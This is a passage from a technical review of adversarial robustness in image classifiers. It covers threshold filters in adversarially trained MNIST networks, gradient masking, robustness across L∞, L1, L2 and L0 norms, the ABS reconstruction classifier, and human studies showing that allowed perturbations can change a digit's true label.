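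| Pixel value | 0.6(x − 0.3) | 1.34(x − 0.3) | 0.86(x − 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

Changes to a blank background therefore have almost no effect on this network, but changes to ink still affect it. If the attacker lowers a pixel from 1 to 0.7, two of the outputs fall by 43% and the third drops to zero.

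If the classifier ignored the background, the attack would fail in the earlier example of a linear gap between logits, where a budget of 0.3 let the attacker shift the gap by nearly twice its size. If 600 of the 784 pixels are background, about half of the other 184 can still move in the harmful direction. Each shifts the gap by 0.015, for a total of 1.38, which is less than half of what the attacker needs.

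The later layers had changed too. Second-layer weights were sparser and covered a wider range than in the ordinary network. In the output layer, the constants added to each digit's logit were far from equal, and the pattern was very similar in both adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the networks had come to predict them less readily.

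They also built these features into networks by hand, hoping to get robustness without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so the filters can't fully explain the robustness. An attack can still alter ink and grey edges despite the filters, and the later layers probably need adversarial training to become less sensitive to those changes.

### Why near-binary data are easier

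Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had more success with thresholds. Their paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, begins with a theoretical comparison of two artificial datasets, each with two classes in $d$ dimensions. In one, each class's examples are normally distributed around a central point. In the other, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and takes its class's usual value somewhat more than half the time. A single training example can be enough to classify either kind of data with at most 1% error.

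To withstand L∞ changes of a fixed size, any classifier for the normally distributed data needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as are needed without an attacker, apart from a logarithmic factor. Linear classifiers for the two-valued data also need many more examples. But a classifier that first applies a threshold at 0 to the two-valued data needs no extra examples, because the threshold undoes any change smaller than 1.

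On MNIST, too, a threshold layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, without any other change to the network or the training algorithm.

### Six classifiers under three norms

A budget of 0.1 is a mild test on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, used the standard L∞ budget of 0.3 and also measured robustness in L2 and L0. They compared six classifiers:

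- an ordinary convolutional network (CNN)
- a CNN of the same design, trained and tested on rounded images
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image
- the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released
- analysis by synthesis (ABS), a new design that tries to reconstruct the image as each digit in turn
- Binary ABS, which does the same after rounding the image.

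The nearest-neighbour classifier had a clean accuracy of 96.9%, and the others had between 98.5% and 99.1%.

The attacks included FGSM, iterated gradient attacks with and without momentum, and DeepFool. Schott and colleagues ran these with the network's own gradients where possible, and again with gradients estimated from small changes to the image. They also tried changes computed on a substitute network, random noise, and attacks that use only the classifier's final answer. To get gradients through the rounding step, they treated it as having a slope of 1. They then made each pixel's change as small as possible without altering the rounded image, by moving the pixel back to its original value or to 0.5.

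For each image, they kept the smallest change from any attack that caused a misclassification. The table shows accuracy at one budget per norm, with the median distance in brackets.

| Classifier | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| CNN on rounded images | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
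| Mądry and colleagues | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

In L∞, rounding alone raised the ordinary CNN's accuracy under attack from 0% to 64%, most of the way to the adversarially trained network's 88%. The rounded CNN's remaining losses under attack must have come from grey pixels, since the attacker can't flip any others at this budget. This result is compatible with the failure of the hand-built networks, because rounding at 0.5 restores ink as well as background. The 64% is only an upper bound. The strongest single attack left 67%, and because rounding makes gradients uninformative, a better search over the grey pixels might lower the figure further.

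Rounding slightly weakened the CNN in L2, lowering its median distance from 1.1 to 0.9. Raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.5 makes it full ink after rounding, so a tiny change to the image can greatly change the network's input. Even a blank pixel becomes full ink when raised only to 0.5.

### A small change of budget reverses the ranking

At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network is more accurate than Binary ABS, by 88% to 77%. Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would be well ahead at a budget of 0.35. The medians support this. A change of 0.34 or less is enough to make the adversarially trained network misclassify half the images, so its accuracy at 0.35 is at most about 50%. Binary ABS doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44.

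The adversarially trained network loses 38 points between 0.3 and 0.34. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same sharp drop just beyond the training budget. The likely cause is that two of the filters switch on at 0.3. Changes to a blank background have no effect until they exceed that value, after which the attacker can use hundreds of background pixels at once.

The adversarially trained network did even worse on L0 attacks. When the attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount, it got every image wrong, while the ordinary CNN still got 19% right. Schott and colleagues used their own Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the classifier makes a mistake, then restores the pixels one by one as long as the mistake remains. For half the images, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the adversarially trained network. During adversarial training, no blank pixel rises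 above 0.3, so the network probably learns to treat anything well above that as reliable evidence of ink.

Schott and colleagues conclude that the defence "overfits" the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh find the word somewhat unfair, because the network was trained to resist L∞ changes and does exactly that. Both descriptions fit the data. The 88% score fairly measures robustness to L∞ changes of up to 0.3, but it is almost no guide to robustness against other changes that are about as visible.

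### Why gradient attacks fail in L2

Someone who tested the network with only gradient attacks could easily have missed its weakness in L2. The table gives the median L2 distance that several attacks found on two of the classifiers.

| L2 attack | Ordinary CNN | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Iterated gradient attack | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, with estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 |
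| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. On the ordinary CNN, it did about as well as the gradient attacks. On the adversarially trained network, it found changes less than a third as long as the shortest ones found by attacks using the network's own gradients.

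The L0 result also rules out a median L2 length of 4.8. Half the images have a harmful change of at most four pixels, and each pixel can change by at most 1, so the L2 length of such a change is at most $\sqrt4=2$.

Tramèr and Boneh trace the discrepancy to the threshold filters, which have a slope of zero below 0.3. This doesn't hinder an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3, who can't push a blank pixel past the threshold anyway. An L2 attacker can turn a few blank pixels into ink and switch the filters on. But the loss stays flat until those pixels cross the threshold and then jumps, so the gradient at the original image is nearly zero for every blank pixel and doesn't help the attacker choose which ones to change. The network therefore masks its gradients in L2 but not in L∞.

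They confirmed this on 1,000 test images with an adversarially trained network of the same design. At an L2 budget of 2, the network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 78.4% under CW, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 91.1% accuracy compared with 98.5% under a gradient-free attack. CW had beaten defensive distillation by using logits instead of probabilities, but that doesn't help here because the gradients vanish in the first layer, before the softmax.

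*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found a strong correlation between threshold filters and weakness to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

In Tramèr and Boneh's results, the network trained against L∞ changes did better under L2 PGD than a network trained against L2 PGD, which kept 74.7% accuracy. The second network would therefore have had a lower training loss if it had learned thresholds, even though thresholds would have left it nearly defenceless against the Boundary Attack. Training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss and real robustness, but using a strong gradient attack in training doesn't guarantee this outcome.

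### Robustness to several norms at once

If a network resists attacks only in the norm it was trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it on several norms. Tramèr and Boneh ran an L∞, an L1 and an L2 attack on each training image and trained on whichever result raised the loss most. The table shows accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks in each norm. The last column counts an image as misclassified if an attack in any norm succeeds.

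| Training | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L1, ε = 10 | L2, ε = 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

L∞ training made almost no difference against L1 and L2 attacks. Training on all three norms helped a great deal, but the network did worse in each norm than a network trained for that norm alone. Without conflict between the norms, a single network could in principle have reached 71.8% in the last column. Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking, because this network had also learned thresholds.

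Some conflict between L∞ and L1 robustness may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for an artificial dataset with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features that lean only slightly towards it. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features a little so that they lean towards the wrong class, while an L1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature.

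After the L∞ attack, an example from class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example from class −1 looks exactly the same after the L1 attack. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong in one of the two cases, so its accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%. Always guessing the same class already reaches that limit. Tramèr and Boneh note that real images are far more complicated, and their MNIST network did much better than this limit.

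Robustness in L∞ also does not carry over to changes that pixel norms describe poorly. When the attacker could also rotate a digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, the L∞-trained network was only 0.2% accurate. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to 83.8%, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller L∞ change reduced it to 62.6%.

Because of results like these, Tramèr and Boneh argue against abandoning MNIST as a benchmark. Thresholds make it easy to defend against attacks within a single L∞ budget, but they make it harder for a network to resist attacks under several norms.

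### Classifying a digit by reconstructing it

ABS was an attempt to avoid these problems with a different kind of classifier. Instead of learning what separates the digits, it learns what each digit looks like. Schott and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder includes a generator that turns a short list of numbers into an image, in this case eight numbers. To classify an image, ABS works as follows:

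1. For each digit, try 8,000 random lists of eight numbers and keep the one whose generated image fits best.
2. Improve that list with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score the digit by how close the generated image is to the real one in L2, with a penalty if the eight numbers are unusual.
4. Choose the digit with the best score.

This design limits how fast the scores can change. Ignore the penalty, and suppose that the best reconstruction as a 7 is at a distance $d_7=3$ from the image, while the best as any other digit is at $d_c=6$. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 length of ε, the distance to the 7 grows by at most ε and the distance to the other digit shrinks by at most ε. The answer can't change as long as

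$$\varepsilon<\frac{d_c-d_7}{2}=1.5 .$$

With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated a mean guaranteed distance of 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best reconstruction for each digit. They argue that the search nearly always comes very close, but the guarantee is still not a strict certificate.

Under attack, ABS had by far the best L2 results, with 80% accuracy at a budget of 1.5 against 35% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but ABS kept only 8% accuracy in L∞. Binary ABS, which rounds the image, reached 77% in L∞ but fell to 39% in L2, so neither version is robust in all three norms. Starting from random noise, Schott and colleagues also produced unrecognisable images that both the ordinary CNN and the adversarially trained network classified as digits with at least 90% confidence, but they couldn't do this with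 ABS.

The attack results for ABS need more caution than those for an ordinary network, because an attacker can't easily calculate gradients through its search for a reconstruction. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. To compensate, they designed an attack for ABS that moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction as a wrong digit. The median L2 distance was 2.7 for this attack, 3.1 for an iterated attack with estimated gradients and 2.4 for DeepFool, so DeepFool was stronger than the tailored attack. They also released the model and invited others to attack it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* treats the published scores as upper bounds, partly because the original tests used no restarts.

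The usual standardised test, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), doesn't settle how robust ABS is either, because it excludes classifiers that run an optimisation during classification, as ABS does. It also excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero because they round their inputs. Standard attacks are unreliable on both kinds, and each such defence needs its own attack. The robustness of ABS is therefore much less certain than that of the adversarially trained network, which many independent researchers have attacked.

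ABS has also not worked well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unmodified test images correctly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) states that Binary ABS applies only to greyscale images.

### The same training on photographs

Adversarial training does work on photographs, but much less well. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the same method to train a CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The L∞ budget was 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST budget.

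RobustBench gives the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at this budget, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. The top entry, from 2024, raises this to 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Even the best listed defence loses about 20 points to changes of eight grey levels per colour value, while on MNIST the 2017 method loses about ten points to changes of 76 grey levels.

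Too little data seems to be part of the problem. Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, when attacked, correctly classified almost all of its training images but only 47% of test images. On MNIST, training and test accuracy under attack stayed close. The top RobustBench entry fits this explanation, since its designers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images.

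Thresholds offer no comparable shortcut on photographs because many colour values lie in the middle of the range, where even a small change can move them across a threshold. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

### Changing the pixels but not the pictures

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values, so comparing them can't show how much the values matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the values in each dataset but kept the images recognisable. They made MNIST less binary by blurring each image, then taking the darker of the blurred and original values at every pixel, which puts a grey halo around the strokes. They made CIFAR-10 more binary by pushing every colour value towards 0 or 1. At their saturation level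 of 16, for example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91.

Ding and colleagues altered the whole dataset, trained a new network on it, and attacked the altered images, so these changes were not defences.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 and 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
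| MNIST, moderately smoothed | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 and 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Accuracy under attack changed a great deal, while clean accuracy barely changed except when rounding removed too much detail from the photographs. Smoothing lowered MNIST accuracy under attack by 12 points, and saturation level 16 nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 figure. The attack budgets were the usual 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 throughout.

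All the accuracy figures under attack come from fairly light PGD runs of 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so heavier attacks would probably lower them. But certified results on MNIST show the same pattern. With a form of certified training, Ding and colleagues could prove robustness at a budget of 0.3 on 97% of rounded digits, but on only about 62% of the original digits.

Fashion-MNIST is a useful check because its pictures are harder to classify than digits. Ding and colleagues found that reducing these pictures to black-and-white outlines made them even harder to classify but easier to defend. Ordinary clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, while a PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

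Ding and colleagues tested two simple explanations. One is that pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which limits the attacker. When they let PGD go beyond the valid range so that every pixel could move both ways, accuracy fell by two points on rounded MNIST and hardly at all on the other datasets, so this limit isn't the main reason.

The other explanation is that binary images of different classes are farther apart. To test this, researchers reduced the contrast of rounded MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a smoothed version. Accuracy under PGD was 98.6% on the low-contrast rounded images and 91.3% on the smoothed ones, so distance can't be the full explanation either.

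Thresholding would account for this last result, although Ding and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. The reduced contrast turns pixel values of 0 and 1 into about 0.09 and 0.91. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise the lower value to 0.39 and reduce the higher one to 0.61, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. The halo in the smoothed images contains values near 0.5, which no threshold can restore.

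Everyday differences between photographs, such as exposure, can affect robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened the CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, clean accuracy stayed almost the same but robust accuracy varied widely. The same training method could therefore get quite different robustness scores on two sets of photographs of the same objects.

### Detectors that worked only on digits

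Defences that try to detect attacked images, instead of classifying them correctly, show a similar gap between digits and photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Two of the detectors made attacks noticeably harder, but only on simple datasets.

Two other detectors used networks trained to recognise attacked images. One gave the classifier an eleventh class for them, and the other used a separate network. Carlini and Wagner first ran their L2 attack on the undefended classifier, without trying to evade the detectors. On MNIST, the detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% only by also rejecting 40% of the unmodified images.

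The MNIST result depended on an attacker who ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded on every MNIST image. The average L2 change was 2.26 with the eleventh class and 2.31 with the separate network, compared with 2.05 without either defence. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks needed changes less than 5% larger than without a defence. Carlini and Wagner concluded that MNIST has "somewhat different security properties than CIFAR" and warned against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone.

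## Whether the digit is still the same digit

Robust accuracy compares a network's answers on altered images with the labels of the original images. The comparison is fair only if no allowed change turns the digit into a different one. Mądry and colleagues intended the set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people, and left better measures of similarity to future research. On MNIST, an L∞ budget of 0.3 is large enough to turn some digits into different ones, and at 0.4 a person with an image editor can do this to most digits.

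### The limit at 0.5

With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square, so no classifier's robust accuracy can be much above 10%. A higher score means that the attack failed to find this simple change.

Sabre, a published defence that processes each image before a network classifies it, had a reported accuracy of about 93% at a budget of 0.5, more than 80 percentage points above this limit. A leading security conference had accepted the Sabre paper. Carlini (2024) examined the defence in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the results and a checklist for evaluating defences, and GPT-4's output identified the score as impossible.

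The cause was a single line in the evaluation code, which replaced the gradient of the processing step with a slope of 1. That method is meant for steps without a useful gradient, but this step had one. When Carlini removed the line, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%. It fell to 0% when he also used 100 attack steps instead of 7.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) also reports scores that look too high. A network trained towards a budget of 0.5 had 80% accuracy under PGD, but this fell to 30% when PGD used 200 steps of 0.005. Even 30% is about three times the maximum possible at that budget on any dataset with ten equally common classes.

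At a budget just below 0.5, a threshold can still separate ink from background, so the original digit can in principle be recovered. But at a budget of 0.45, the attacker can also draw the strokes of another digit at that grey level, which a person can see but the threshold removes.

Carlini and colleagues note that people can often read MNIST digits through noise of up to 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. But noise is a mild test because it rarely resembles the strokes of another digit.

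### When the digit changes but the answer doesn't

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images that the usual score gets wrong in this way. An invariance example is an altered image $x^*$ that people read as a different digit although the network's answer stays the same. If $h(x^*)$ is the digit that people see, the conditions are

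$$\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad c(x^*)=c(x)=y,\qquad h(x^*)\neq y .$$

People must also see some digit. An unreadable smudge doesn't count.

| | Digit that people see | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | stays the same | changes |
| Invariance example | changes | stays the same |

The network is wrong about the altered image in both cases, but robust accuracy counts an invariance example as a correct answer.

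The same researchers published a first version of the study a year earlier, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). It uses the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. If the classifier always answers 7, no attack can change its answer, so it has no ordinary adversarial examples at any budget. But any 7 that an attacker redraws as another digit is an invariance example.

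Their more realistic case is a classifier that rounds pixels at 0.5. They show pairs of images, such as a 1 and a 4, that look different to a person but become identical after rounding. The threshold filters in the adversarially trained MNIST networks have a similar weakness, because an attacker can add strokes with a pixel value of 0.3 to a blank background without changing the network's answer.

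### Why no single budget prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond a few badly chosen budgets:

1. A measure of distance agrees with human judgement only if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer than any image with a different label.
2. Pixel norms don't meet this condition. In one photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of length 19 in L2. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch clearly visible.
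3. For some images, therefore, the nearest image with a different label, at a distance $\varepsilon^*$, is closer than another image that still has the original label.
4. If the budget is below $\varepsilon^*$, robustness within it doesn't guarantee the right answer on the more distant image, so the network may have an ordinary adversarial example there.
5. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*$, a robust network must give its original answer to the nearest image with a different label, which makes that image an invariance example.

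Suppose a 3 becomes an 8 when an attacker closes its gaps with strokes at 0.35, but stays a readable 3 when the whole background darkens to 0.4. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 would cover the darkened background, but it would also require the network to classify the 8 as a 3.

The fourth step shows only that the network may be wrong. It could handle the dark background correctly for some other reason, as people do. The argument therefore proves that robustness within a norm and budget can't rule out both errors, but not that every classifier must make one of them. Choosing a separate budget for each image wouldn't help, because the conflict in the example arises within a single image.

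A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a classifier could store one example of each digit and give every new image the label of the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier could define the measure by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

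### Asking people which digit they see

To find out how often labels change within common budgets, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 random MNIST test images automatically. Their method used none of the classifiers they planned to test, so they could give the same images to people and to every network:

1. Take training images of other digits and rotate, shift, skew and resize them slightly.
2. Find the one closest to the test image. For an L∞ budget, consider only target digits that tend to give convincing results, such as a 4 or a 7 when the test image is a 1.
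3. For an L∞ budget, move each pixel of the test image towards the chosen image as far as the budget allows.
4. For L0, divide the pixels that differ most into groups, and copy only the groups that seem necessary to change the digit.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit. They agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unmodified images.

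| Change | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a person succeeded more than twice as often as the automated method, so the method is weak there. At 0.3, the person did little better, which suggests that the budget was the main obstacle. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the label can't change, so these percentages are estimates of the minimum share of images at risk.

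The 21% may be too high for the stated rule. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues report that people agreed on a new digit for 14 of 100 images at 0.3 and on the original digit for 74, but the paper's table gives 21%. The higher figure may include images on which a new digit was the most common answer but got less than 70% of the answers. Both versions used the most common answer to choose which images to test the networks on.

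### How the networks answered

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the networks only the automated images whose labels had changed. The table shows how often each network agreed with people.

| Network | L0 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD-trained in L∞, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained in L2, ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

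Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 for every network, because a larger change is more likely to alter the network's answer too. The L∞-trained network in the second row was trained only for 0.3, so the results at 0.4 are not a fair test of it. Binary ABS, the classifier that rounds an image and tries to reconstruct it, has a published accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks at 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the images whose labels had changed.

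The result at 0.3 comes from 21 images. The ordinary network got seven right and the PGD-trained network got none. If both networks had been equally likely to do better on each of those seven images, the chance of the ordinary network doing better on all seven would have been 1 in 128. But the comparison also depends on the choice of ordinary network. In the 2019 version, the ordinary network also got none right at 0.3, and it scored 54% on the L0 images, slightly below the L∞-trained network's 56%.

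Another experiment gives better evidence that adversarial training itself has this effect. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks trained with larger budgets matched people's labels for the altered images less often. Even budgets below 0.1 made the networks more vulnerable to invariance examples than ordinary training did.

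Vulnerability to invariance examples extends beyond the perturbation size used in training, although robustness to ordinary attacks mostly does not. A network trained against perturbations of up to 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, but it still did worse than an undefended network on invariance examples of that size.

### A correct proof about the wrong label

Certificates make the same assumption about labels, so they don't solve the problem. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced another form of certified training, and one MNIST network trained this way has certificates for at least 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4.

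Tramèr and colleagues tested that network on all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those that people still gave the original label. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of the images but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time.

A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so the original answer was still acceptable for 63% and 12%. The proof is correct and the network behaved as guaranteed, but the guarantee is that it will repeat the original label even when an attacker has turned the image into another digit.

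The human results can also be used to estimate the score of a perfect classifier, one that always gives the digit people see. The usual formula would count it as wrong on every image whose label could change within the budget. Going by the handmade images, its robust accuracy would be at most about 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. The certified network's 87% at 0.4 is far above that limit.

At 0.3, the conclusion is less certain. The 74% comes from 50 images, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The lower count of 14 label changes in 100 automated attempts would put the limit at 86%. The adversarially trained network's score of 88% or 89% is close to or above these limits. Some of its measured robustness may therefore come from ignoring real changes to the digit, and a further gain of one or two points at this budget might not be an improvement.

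A smaller budget avoids much of this problem. If no change within the budget can alter the digit, robust accuracy measures what it is supposed to measure. Tramèr and colleagues found that training at small budgets made models more vulnerable to invariance examples. Those examples used changes larger than the training budgets, so this side effect doesn't make the score wrong, but the score doesn't measure it.

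### Why excessive robustness goes unnoticed

A network that ignores real changes to a digit can still classify ordinary test images accurately, because the dataset contains few images that would expose the fault. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes of size $r$. The proof doesn't cover how people would label the images in between.

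MNIST leaves large gaps between its classes. Its digits are centred and nearly binary, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version wouldn't contain their invariance examples. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in the dataset but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8 or a 3. One such feature is the number of pixels above 0.5, which helps to identify 8s in MNIST and is hard to change even with a budget of 0.4. But a person can write a thin 8 or a thick 1.

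A simplified version of their theoretical model shows how such a feature can produce a high score. Suppose the true class is the sign of one number, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in nearly every image in the dataset. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.6 can move the first from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true class, but can only lower the second from 1 to 0.4. A classifier that uses only the second number never changes its answer, so its robust accuracy is almost 100%, even though nearly all its answers are wrong once the attacker has changed the true class.

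Ilyas and colleagues attributed ordinary adversarial examples to useful features that small perturbations change too easily. Here, the feature is also useful on the dataset, but it is too hard to change by perturbing the image.

### Attempts at a remedy

More varied training images could help somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly, then altered within an L∞ budget. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew, as we would expect if some of the altered images showed other digits. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but at large budgets they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

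In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues added invariance examples to the training data. They generated 1,000 images with the automated method and had ten people label half of them. For the other half, they used the label of the starting image, which is wrong if the digit has changed. Training an ordinary network on this second half reduced its clean accuracy to 7.9%.

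The same training worked better with human labels, leaving the ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 95.0%. But its accuracy under PGD was still 0%, and its agreement with people on invariance examples fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. Rauter and colleagues got a better balance by training on PGD images and human-labelled invariance examples at the same time. The last column shows agreement with people on the images that Tramèr and colleagues made by hand.

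| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and invariance examples together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The results fluctuated during training, and the network had earlier reached 87% and 76%. Rauter and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD on only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

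Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh tried to learn a better measure of distance during training (*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, 2022). Accuracy on invariance examples rose from 85.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy under FGSM, the only ordinary attack they used, barely changed. They generated the invariance examples automatically and don't mention having people check the labels. Their method also trains the network to represent each of these images more like the original, which is wrong if the digit has changed. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the method protects against invariance attacks.

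### The same question on photographs

Perturbations within the budgets used for photographs can also change an image's correct label. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that raising the CIFAR-10 training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to a conflict in training, since an attack at the larger budget can make a frog look partly like a deer while the network is still trained to answer "frog".

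Their remedy lets the network give the original answer with less than full confidence, but only when an attack has visibly changed the image. For these images, the network is trained to match a mixture of its own predictions for the original image and for a more heavily altered version. People don't have to label images during training, but the method uses the network's predictions in place of human judgement.

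Even the standard budget of 8/255 may be too large for some photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) collected the 2,629 altered test images that their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified. That network tops the RobustBench ranking, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the images, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

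The mistaken assumption about labels makes this network look less robust than it is, because its score includes errors on images that people also misread. Without the 727 images, its accuracy rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get about 90% of the altered images right, assuming people make no mistakes on those the network classified correctly. All three judges belonged to the research team, so both the 727 and the 90% are rough estimates.
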